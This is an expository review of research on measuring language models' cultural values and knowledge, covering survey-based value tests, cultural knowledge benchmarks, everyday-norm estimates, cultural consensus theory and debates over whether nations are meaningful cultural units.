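One step on a four-point question is a third of the scale, so a model would exceed the 0.114 threshold by moving one step on a little over a third of the questions. A national average is also steadier than one model's answers, because it pools the answers of many people. The comparison is still fair for a study that uses such questions to decide which country a model resembles. If reversing the options moves the model further than the usual distance between countries, a different order could change which country is nearest.

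Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models might reveal without being asked about them. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. They made 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and asked the models to rate the letters. Asking for a short explanation significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions, most of all long-term orientation. Having the model rate the letters separately instead of side by side also changed the ratings on three dimensions, as did telling it to act as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected most dimensions, but less strongly.

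Some of these changes are more substantial than reversing the options. A career coach might admire a letter that a hiring manager finds boastful, and people also judge things differently when they see them side by side. The experiment didn't have human recruiters do the same tasks, so it can't show that the models were less consistent than people.

Khan and colleagues next tested extrapolability, the assumption that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model complete Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its countries. They then grouped countries with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set of dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions agreed with those based on all six little better than chance.

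The real national scores had the same problem, so it isn't unique to language models. Hofstede's dimensions measure different things, so finding that a model is close to Japan on individualism gives little reason to expect the same on indulgence. This weakens any study that assigns a model to a culture after asking about a few values.

The third assumption, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. Khan and colleagues told the models to imagine that they came from one of the 15 countries and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. The average distance between the models and the national samples was 6.14 times the average distance between one country and another. A program then used half of the questions and human answers to search for a better prompt, and the prompt it found reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even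 with that prompt, a model's answers were on average further from those of the chosen country than another country's answers were.

Part of this distance comes from comparing single answers with averages. If a country's average falls halfway between "agree" and "disagree", either answer is 0.17 away, which is more than 0.114. This is unlikely to explain a ratio of six, but it makes the ratio of 1.94 less damning. Khan and colleagues also asked the models to play a person, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues later found that most models do better when asked for a prediction. The results are strong evidence that steering by role play is unreliable, but they don't rule out better methods.

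*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using prompts that forced the model to choose between two outcomes. In a final experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would save a person from one country or another, using 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it preferred some nationalities. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time.

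The neutral answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. The preferences from the forced choice could still affect who came first in a system that had to rank people. But the experiment shows that a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a way of breaking ties. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running such tests, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result. Khan and colleagues don't claim that these evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

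### Averaging over many wordings

One response is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers. Nguyen and Ahmad did this with the ten questions from the map, using 12 models, most of them small, and 30 versions of the instructions. Each version combined one of ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.

Two of the models could not be placed on the map because Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. With a neutral tone, the other ten all fell in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. The average position of the ten was close to the one Tao and colleagues found for the GPT models.

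The positions of individual models were much less stable. Changing the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.11. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its original one in 25 of 29 other versions. Most of these changes were probably small, because the ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

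Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. The noise is how much the model's answers vary between random runs plus how much they vary between wordings, and the signal is how much the 12 models differ from one another. The noise exceeded the signal in 42% of cases. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another. It is less relevant to whether a model's answers differ from Jordanians', because the signal doesn't include differences between models and countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from any Jordanian's.

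Averaging therefore supports the finding that models lean towards self-expression values when they answer such surveys in English, but not a precise statement such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland". Averages also depend on which wordings the researcher includes, and they can't replace answers a model refuses to give.

### Asking about particular situations

Another response is to replace general questions with realistic ones. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, built a dataset called Re³Culture with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants completed two standard values questionnaires, one based on the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They also chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, on topics such as family duties and work. For each question,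 they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. The dataset covers more than 6,000 of these questions.

Yao and colleagues then checked whether the Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher in a particular situation. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's priorities also changed with the topic. They gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction in questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices.

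The 53% may be too low. A language model mapped the values people ranked onto Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes would have pulled the result towards chance. The researchers also chose questions on which several priorities seemed reasonable, where a person's general outlook is probably least informative. Even so, the result weakens the case for using questionnaires to judge a chatbot. A model could closely match Korean answers about the importance of tradition and still give a Korean user poor advice about moving away from elderly parents.

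Situated questions are closer to what people ask chatbots, so they better test the help that users receive. But a researcher can describe the same family quarrel in many ways, and the model's answer may still change with the wording.

### Matching the average and missing the disagreement

Suppose half of a country's survey respondents rate the acceptability of divorce 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, so the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 would be close to the average, but it wouldn't represent any of the respondents. Researchers who use the Inglehart-Welzel map can't detect this, because they reduce each country to its average answers.

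Scoring whole distributions helps if the researcher also collects a distribution from the model. One way is to ask the same questions many times and let the model choose its words partly at random. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared this with always taking the most likely words, using four small models and 143 WVS questions. It reported the mean squared difference, which is the squared gap between the model's average answer and a country's, averaged over all questions. By the same measure, the United States and Britain differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference from the United States was 0.188 with the most likely words but only 0.022 with repeated random runs. The choice of method could therefore have determined whether a researcher called the model very unlike Americans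 or about as close to them as some Europeans are.

A model can match a population's average answer on every question and still misrepresent how people's opinions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, both among people and across a model's runs. The Mistral set-up that came closest to people's average answers had a pattern of correlations that differed more from the American pattern than any two countries in the study differed from each other. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's, as if each simulated respondent followed a rigid ideology.

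*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 193 WVS questions. A model trained on Reddit posts from particular groups, such as Germans or conservatives, matched the groups' answers to individual questions better than a model that was only told to play a member of the group. The role-playing model was slightly better at reproducing the links between answers, but neither reproduced them well. The researchers calculated these links across only ten groups, so the small difference may not mean much.

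Training a model to match survey answers can further reduce the disagreement among the people it simulates. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on WVS responses from 14 countries. All six then matched individual respondents more closely, but by giving the most popular answer more often than people do. The number of different options they chose fell close to one, compared with 3.61 for people. On some questions they moved towards the middle of the scale, which is a safe choice under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for near misses. The paper's main measure of diversity also fell sharply, but it compares simulated people from different countries, so it doesn't measure how much disagreement remained within each country.

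Re³Culture similarly found that models simulating its four communities varied less between demographic groups than real participants did. The models' answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. A government that used such a model to test reactions to a new pension law might get mostly the conventional view and learn least about the views of people who are about to retire.

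### If a model has no stable values

Khan and colleagues suspect that models largely construct their answers to suit the question. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether GPT-4o's values are more Finnish than Dutch, and improving the questionnaire wouldn't change that.

Some of this research would still be useful as a test of cultural knowledge, since a model can predict a population's answers without sharing its values. Wedgwood and colleagues found an improvement when they asked for predictions, which is best read as evidence of such knowledge.

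A developer can also measure how a model behaves in one product, where the instructions stay the same and users ask similar things. Suppose a Korean bank offers a chatbot for financial advice, and customers ask whether to support their parents or save for a flat. The bank can collect several hundred real questions, vary the wording as customers do, and have Koreans of different ages judge the answers. If the chatbot nearly always recommends saving for the flat, customers will get one-sided advice whether or not the model has a stable preference for independence.

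## Knowledge tests: customs, food and everyday norms

Tests of cultural knowledge, unlike value surveys, have right and wrong answers. To mark a model's answer about what Greek children eat at school, researchers must first decide which snacks count as correct. They usually choose the groups to study, collect questions, ask informants from each group to answer them, combine the answers into an answer key and score the model against it. Most of the problems come from the answer key, because people from the same country often give different answers.

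### Five informants per country

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a test of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and the researchers removed any that fitted only one country. They asked the remaining 500 questions about every place, in English and the local language. Using the same questions everywhere makes the countries easy to compare, but it leaves out customs that only one of them has.

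Five local informants answered each question, giving up to three short answers each. They often disagreed, and the most popular answer got an average of 3.16 votes out of five. Myung and colleagues handled this disagreement differently in the test's two formats. When a model writes a short answer, it gets a mark if any of the five informants gave the same answer, so a snack named by only one Greek informant would count. When the model chooses from a list, only the most popular answer is correct, and the other options are answers from other countries.

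The short-answer format is much stricter about wording. The scoring program checks for matching words. It allows for different endings and accents, but rejects a correct answer that nobody listed.

In a 2024 study, models scored an average of 79% on questions about the United States but only 12% on Amharic questions about Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best model in the study, often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous local dish, regardless of the question.

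Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the test to 33 pairs of language and place and ran a competition on it. They reported results on the new questions separately, because developers might have trained models on the public 2024 set. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, matching the best competing team, and Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 52%. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% for Singapore in English.

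Part of that range reflects the language of the questions. When the questions about Morocco were in English, GPT-4.1's score rose to 43.4%, and for Ireland it rose from 41% in Irish to 60% in English. For France, it did better in French. Moroccan Arabic also has no single standard spelling, so the scoring program may have rejected some correct answers. Still, the low score on Morocco in English suggests that GPT-4.1 lacked many of the facts.

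### Filtering for agreement

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let contributors choose their own topics. A contributor might describe how Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned the description into a multiple-choice question, which the contributor revised to make it harder for a model. Five people from the same country or region answered each question and could tick more than one option. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

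This filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes customs on which people in a country differ. Some of the discarded questions were probably obscure or badly worded. Others were too local. People in England couldn't answer questions about Wales, so Chiu and colleagues sent those to people living in Wales. The recruitment platform offered such detailed groups only for Britain and the United States, so a custom known only in the Peruvian Amazon would probably have failed the vote.

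Chiu and colleagues scored the same questions in two formats. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and gets a mark only if it is right about all four. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models they tested, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.5% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people. These scores are now old, as OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

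The easy version is easier than it looks, since a program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the hard version exaggerates how little the models knew. A model that got 89% of individual judgements right, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all four judgements on a question right only about 63% of the time. The human score is high partly because the researchers had already removed questions on which people disagreed.

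The models' weakness was clearer when a question had several right answers. For example, a model asked what utensils Chinese people usually use might accept chopsticks but reject spoons. The models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with more than one, while people's scores on the two types differed by only about six points.

### Borrowing an authority

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that teaches the public about other cultures and draws on interviews with community members. GPT-4 turned the site's etiquette advice for 75 countries into 2,633 short stories with no named location. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The rule for Egypt is that a guest should leave a little food, so Michael's behaviour would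 be unacceptable there.

Rao and colleagues varied how much they told the models. In 2024, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of the stories correctly when it was given the rule. The best models scored 59% to 63% when given only the country and a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort, and 51% to 56% when given only the country. Guessing would score about a third, as there were three possible answers (yes, no and neutral).

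Some of the "neutral" answers are debatable. In a story set in Mexico, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The expected answer is neutral, because the rule for that story is about complimenting the food. A Mexican reader who hadn't seen the rule might well call sharing lunch acceptable, and that answer would be marked wrong.

The test did not require an Egyptian to confirm the Egyptian rules. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories, mainly to see whether each story matched its rule and the Atlas. A high score therefore shows agreement with the Atlas, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas records only the dominant account of each country.

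OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions written by 261 specialists, including a chess grandmaster, a Punjabi composer and a professor who studies Odishan temples. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, an expert listed the points a good answer should include or avoid and gave each a weight. A second model checks which of these criteria an answer meets.

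This allows long answers and partial credit, which makes the test more like real use. Other experts reviewed the questions and ideal answers, but their approval doesn't show how many Indians would agree. That matters for questions about everyday life, but hardly for those about temple architecture, where a professor knows more than most worshippers.

The news site Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40%. The score was low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. OpenAI warns that this selection may disadvantage its own models. It also warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions.

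| Test | Who supplied the answers | Groups | Treatment of disagreement | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Five local people per question | 16 countries and regions, later 33 pairs of language and place | Any informant's short answer counts, but only the most popular one in multiple choice | GPT-4.1: 59.5% on new short-answer questions (2026) |
| CulturalBench | Five local people per question | 45 countries and regions | Four of five must agree, or the question goes | o1: 89.6% easy, 61.5% hard (2024 model) |
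| NormAd | Cultural Atlas, through stories by GPT-4 | 75 countries | The Atlas's account stands | Best models: 51% to 56% with only the country named (2024) |
| IndQA | 261 experts | 12 languages used in India | Experts review and revise the answers | GPT-5: below 40% (2025) |

Scores on such tests can rise quickly. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture that uses images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0. So the older results for CulturalBench and NormAd are weak evidence of how well the best models perform now.

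### When agreement counts as knowledge

Anthropologists had to judge informants' answers long before anyone tested a language model. A fieldworker who asks villagers which diseases are contagious may get conflicting replies and have no answer key to check them against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a mathematical solution, now called cultural consensus theory. The University of Manchester's *Cultural Consensus Analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

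The idea is that people who know an answer will agree, while people who are guessing will often differ. The theory assumes the same answer key applies to everybody and that people answer independently. It also assumes each person has a fixed competence, D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question in the test. A person who doesn't know the answer picks at random from the L options.

Take two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.7 and a question with four options. They can give the same answer in three ways:

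- Both know the answer, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- One knows it and the other guesses correctly, with probability (0.8 × 0.3)/4 + (0.7 × 0.2)/4 = 0.095.
- Neither knows it but both make the same guess, with probability (0.2 × 0.3)/4 = 0.015.

These add up to 0.67. In general, the probability that two informants agree is

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

In practice, the researcher works backwards from people's agreement to their competences, without needing the correct answers. If two people agree on 67% of the questions, removing the effect of guessing gives a product of their competences, D₁D₂, of 0.56. That isn't enough to find either competence, but adding a third person gives three pairs. If their products are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the competences must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

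With more informants, the researcher can also check whether a shared answer key exists. Five people form ten pairs but have only five competence scores, so no set of scores may fit the agreement in all ten pairs. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in a table of correlations or agreements, shows whether one competence score per person explains nearly all the agreement. If one key exists, the main factor should be several times as large as the next, and nobody should have a negative score on it.

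Romney and colleagues tried this on interviews from a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for only 8%. Their average competence was 0.82. But when 23 people said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold medicine, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the scores on the largest factor were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

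A majority vote would have hidden this. Twelve of the 23 informants put diabetes in the "not cold" group, so a model that gave the other answer would have been marked wrong. CulturalBench's rule that four of five people must agree protects against such narrow majorities. But the rule applies to each question separately, so it can't show whether the same people keep disagreeing with the others across the whole test.

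Consensus theory also gives more weight to informants who know more. Suppose one person with a competence of 0.9 calls a statement true, and two people with competences of 0.2 call it false. On true-or-false questions, the first person is right 95% of the time and each of the others 60%, so the statement has about an 89% chance of being true, even though the majority called it false.

The method can still fail when many people share a mistake. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 statements whose answers were known, and recovered the correct answer to 39. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. That statement can be checked in an encyclopedia, but if an anthropologist wants to know what people believe about contagion, the shared belief is the right answer even when a doctor would disagree.

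Many questions about customs fall between the two. When informants say what schoolchildren usually eat, they give their impression of other people's habits, and five of them could share the same mistaken impression, such as naming a traditional snack that children now rarely eat. To rule that out, researchers would need to record what children eat.

Five informants can be enough if they know the subject well. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given true-or-false question correctly with 99% confidence. But this assumes that all nine share a culture. Madhusudan and colleagues found regional differences within India, which suggest that five friends from Chennai might agree perfectly about wedding gifts and be wrong about Punjab. The theory also gives a low competence score to someone who accurately describes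 a minority custom, which is one reason some anthropologists distrust answer keys altogether.

Benchmark builders who keep each informant's answers could run the same check. They would need to adapt it for questions with several right answers, perhaps by treating each option as a separate true-or-false question. If they found no shared answer key, they could report the range of answers instead of marking one as correct.

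### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Some cultural differences are matters of degree. People in two countries may both accept arguing at a party, but one group may accept it more readily. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) studies such differences by comparing models' estimates with average ratings from the Global Study of Everyday Norms.

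That study asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Participants rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to imagine that people from a named society had rated the scenario and to estimate their average rating. They asked each question five times for each society and averaged the estimates. They tested GPT-5 first, then publicly registered two predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

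The table shows the size of the models' estimated differences between societies as a percentage of the differences in the survey. It also gives two correlations. The one between societies shows how well a model identified which societies were more accepting of a given scenario, and the one within societies shows how well it identified which scenarios people in a given society found more acceptable. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

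| Model | Size of estimated differences | Correlation between societies | Correlation within societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models made societies look far too similar, as Eriksson and colleagues had predicted. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. If the ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 mean a model would correctly pick the stricter of two societies about six times in ten, compared with five by chance. Correcting for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

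The high correlations within societies are weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than they seem. Some behaviour is more acceptable than other behaviour almost everywhere, so a model could do well by giving nearly the same ratings for every country. If a study tests one country at a time, a model might get a respectable score for Egypt, for example, by applying these common norms, without any knowledge of Egypt.

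#### Better on kissing than on talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation between societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other models. In general, the models did better on behaviours that objectors were likely to call vulgar, which was the second registered prediction.

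Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. Travel guides, for example, often warn visitors about kissing in public but seldom mention newspapers. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

Estimates were also more accurate for richer and more developed societies. Most of this advantage disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The models may therefore have learned no more about Sweden than about Benin, and Swedish norms may simply be easier to predict.

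#### Algeria and Saudi Arabia

Differences in translation could explain some of the differences between societies in the survey. Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoids this problem, because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each model, Eriksson and colleagues compared the estimated difference between the two countries with the difference measured in the survey. They summarised the match as a slope, where 1 means the model recovered the full measured difference and 0 means it recovered none of it.

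The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 when the prompt was in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 when it was in Arabic, so none of the models reproduced the survey's differences between the two countries. The comparison used only about 30 scenarios and left out kissing, the topic on which the models usually do best, because the Saudi survey didn't cover it. The failure is still serious, since a model that treats Arabic speakers as one group will give Algerian and Saudi users much the same advice.

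#### An imagined America

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by those for the United States.

When Eriksson and colleagues ranked all 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to each model's default norms, the United States came between 4th and 24th, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that the defaults are American. The defaults were closer to the models' answers about the United States than to Americans' own answers. A researcher who compared a model's default only with its answers about named countries would miss this difference.

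The models were not much better at tracking change. A survey about twenty years earlier had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 societies. When Eriksson and colleagues asked for estimates for both periods, three of the models got the direction of change right in only 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right in 65%. Always guessing that norms had become looser would have been right in 56%.

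#### How far to trust the comparison

The survey used convenience samples, and on average 70% of the participants were students. Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' ratings almost perfectly matched those of the full sample, but this is expected when most of the sample are students. Telling GPT-5 to estimate students' opinions barely improved its correlation, from 0.28 to 0.30. The best evidence that the samples reflect national populations comes from three questions about values, on which their answers correlated with those from nationally representative surveys at between 0.73 and 0.85. Older people may still have different norms about flirting or using a phone, in which case a model that described the whole population correctly would score lower against this survey.

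The study also can't establish whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompt failed to elicit it. Using local languages for 16 of the societies improved the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12, so the English prompts had slightly understated the models' knowledge. The five-point scale might also have been too coarse to capture differences in strictness between countries that the models had learned. However, asking more directly and using a scale from 0 to 100 gave similar results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, and newer models may do better.

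### What a high score is worth

A hospital in Casablanca might want a chatbot to help patients plan meals. A high score on new, open-ended questions about Moroccan food would be good evidence that the model knows the common dishes and mealtimes. The same score on a public multiple-choice test would be weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the questions in training or picked the options it associates with the word "Morocco".

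Neither score would show whether the chatbot applies the norms it can identify. A patient who asks for a light supper may not mention Morocco, and Arif and colleagues found that models often gave advice that ignored norms they could identify when asked. The scores also wouldn't show whether the chatbot can tell a Moroccan habit from an Algerian one, or one Moroccan family's habits from another's. Some linguists go further and argue that culture isn't a set of facts to recall at all.

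Like the Korean bank with its financial chatbot, the hospital could have local people grade answers to its own users' questions, with the country's name left out. Where the graders disagree about a meal, the chatbot should probably ask what the patient's family eats.

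## Population data: how far a country is a culture

Most tests of language models treat a country's average survey answers, or the customs its informants agree on, as its culture. Surveys of people make it possible to check how much this leaves out. The usual measure is the between-country share, the fraction of all variation among individuals that is accounted for by the country they belong to. For a single survey question, a researcher works out how much the countries' averages vary and divides this by the variation among everyone who answered:

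between-country share = variance of the country averages / total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, roughly measures how far a typical case lies from the mean.

How much of the variation between people their country accounts for depends on what is measured. Nearly everyone in Britain drives on the left and nearly everyone in France on the right, so country accounts for almost all the variation in which side they drive on. It accounts for much less of the variation in values, such as how much people defer to a boss.

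### What a share of 15% means

Suppose answers to a question about individualism have a total variance of 1, with 15% of it between countries. The variance of the country averages is then 0.15, which gives a standard deviation of √0.15, or 0.39. The other 0.85 is variation between people in the same country, with a standard deviation of 0.92. People therefore typically differ from their country's average much more than country averages differ from the overall average.

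A survey can still measure each country's average precisely. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 0.92/√1,000, or about 0.03. If two countries are 0.39 apart, researchers can be practically certain that their averages differ.

If we pick one person at random from each of these two countries, and answers follow a bell curve, the person from the more individualistic country will be the more individualistic of the two only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even if the countries are three times as far apart, the figure is only 81%. The table gives the result for other shares, again with the two countries' averages one standard deviation of the country averages apart.

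| Between-country share | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 56% |
| 15% | 62% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 98% |

Country can therefore be a good proxy for average values and still predict an individual's values poorly. Treating the average as a fact about each citizen is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. A chatbot would make this mistake if it used Japan's score on a values survey to advise a user with a Japanese address to put the company before the family.

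*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) criticises a stronger version of the fallacy, which treats national culture as the cause of what people do and rules out other influences and their own choices. For example, a manager might blame a Brazilian colleague's late report on Brazilian attitudes to time, when it was late because the colleague's child was ill.

### Do values follow borders?

Researchers in management and psychology have argued for decades about how far a country is a culture, mostly over Hofstede's dimensions. In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney published a critique of Hofstede's method, and Hofstede (2002) replied the same year. He accepted that nations are not the best units for studying cultures but called them "better than nothing", since researchers usually have no others to compare. Critics had also objected that the IBM employees he surveyed can't represent a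 whole country. He answered that he had measured differences between countries, which required only similar samples from each. This works if IBM staff differ from their compatriots in much the same way everywhere. If IBM hired from the elite in one country and the middle class in another, some of the measured difference would be due to class.

In Hofstede's own data, nationality was a weak predictor of individuals' survey answers. He reported in 1980 that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang reanalysed the data in 2005, and McSweeney (2013) summarises their result as roughly 2% to 4%. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because a person who answers the same question twice may give different answers. But even if half of that variation were noise, country would still account for less than 10% of the variance left after removing it.

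In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework or a similar one. They grouped the results into 32 countries and regions and found that country accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the dimension. They concluded that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

Each data point behind this figure was the average of a sample, such as a group of nurses or students, and averaging removes most of the variation between individuals in the same sample. Suppose that, out of 100 units of variation among individuals, 5 come from country, 20 from the kind of sample and 75 from differences between people in the same sample. Country's share among individuals is 5%. If each sample has 200 people, averaging shrinks the 75 units to less than 0.4, and country's share among the averages rises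 to about 20%. Taras and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the much smaller shares in Hofstede's data, and the popular figure of 80% probably understates the share of individual variation that lies within countries.

Taras and colleagues also looked for better ways to group people than by country. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than country did. Country accounted for more of the variation in masculinity than occupation did (18.5% compared with 12.8%). Age and gender were poor groupings throughout. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

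They also report, less convincingly, that country characteristics such as economic freedom and corruption grouped values better than country itself. Sorting countries into six bands of economic freedom ignores differences between countries in the same band, so within a single period it can't capture more of the variation than keeping the countries separate. The apparent advantage must come from countries changing over time, gaps in the data or statistics that favour fewer groups. The result for occupation doesn't have this problem, because people in one country have many occupations.

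Taras and colleagues limit their claim to values. They write that country may even be the best way to group people by language, customs and objects. The two lawyers, for example, might agree about deference to a boss but differ in customs such as what they eat for breakfast.

#### The case for nations

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, defended treating nations as units of culture by comparing the regions inside them. They took World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries and calculated each region's average answers to 26 questions, including several about what children should learn. They then used cluster analysis, which groups the regions with the most similar answers, then the most similar groups, and so on. Most regions were grouped with others from their own country, whereas many should have been grouped with foreign regions if national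 culture meant little. The pattern held for 58 of the 64 regions in the seven African countries, where colonial powers had drawn the borders with little regard for the people living there.

This is consistent with Taras and colleagues, who asked how much of the variation national averages account for, whereas Minkov and Hofstede asked whether those averages are distinct. In the earlier example, a region's average over 300 people has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small compared with the 0.39 by which countries typically differ. A country's regions can therefore have similar averages even though their inhabitants' scores overlap heavily with those of people in other countries.

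Comparing regions may also have made countries look more culturally uniform than they are. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, points out that if two ethnic groups are spread evenly across two provinces, the provinces will have the same average however much the groups differ. He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups, using the 2014–15 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of 35 African countries. The table compares the five countries that appear in both studies.

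| Country | Regions in the largest national cluster (Minkov and Hofstede) | Ethnic and language groups in the largest national cluster (van Pinxteren) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

Across 26 countries south of the Sahara, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with others from their own country, but this varied widely by country. All 12 Liberian groups fell into one cluster, while Uganda's 14 were spread over nine. Nationality may therefore be a reasonable label for a set of average attitudes in Liberia, but it is a poor one in Uganda.

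Van Pinxteren's figure probably still overstates how closely culture follows nationality. Afrobarometer asks mainly about democracy and government, and people who live under the same government have a reason to answer alike whatever their ethnic group. He also kept only questions that correlated with published country scores. However, some groups had as few as 50 respondents, and the resulting noise would have separated a few groups that belonged together.

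Regions can also be useful units of comparison. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* uses answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. It finds that the regions differ in individualism and collectivism much as countries do, and that in both cases the differences are linked to wealth. This supports comparing regions within Russia, but doesn't show that regions are better units than countries, since countries show the same pattern.

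Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) instead measured the cultural distance between pairs of countries. They used a statistic from genetics that amounts to the between-country share of the variance for two countries at a time. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to a question. The average is 55%, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each country is 0.15 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.15², or 0.0225. The between-country share is therefore about 9%, even though the countries differ by 30 percentage points.

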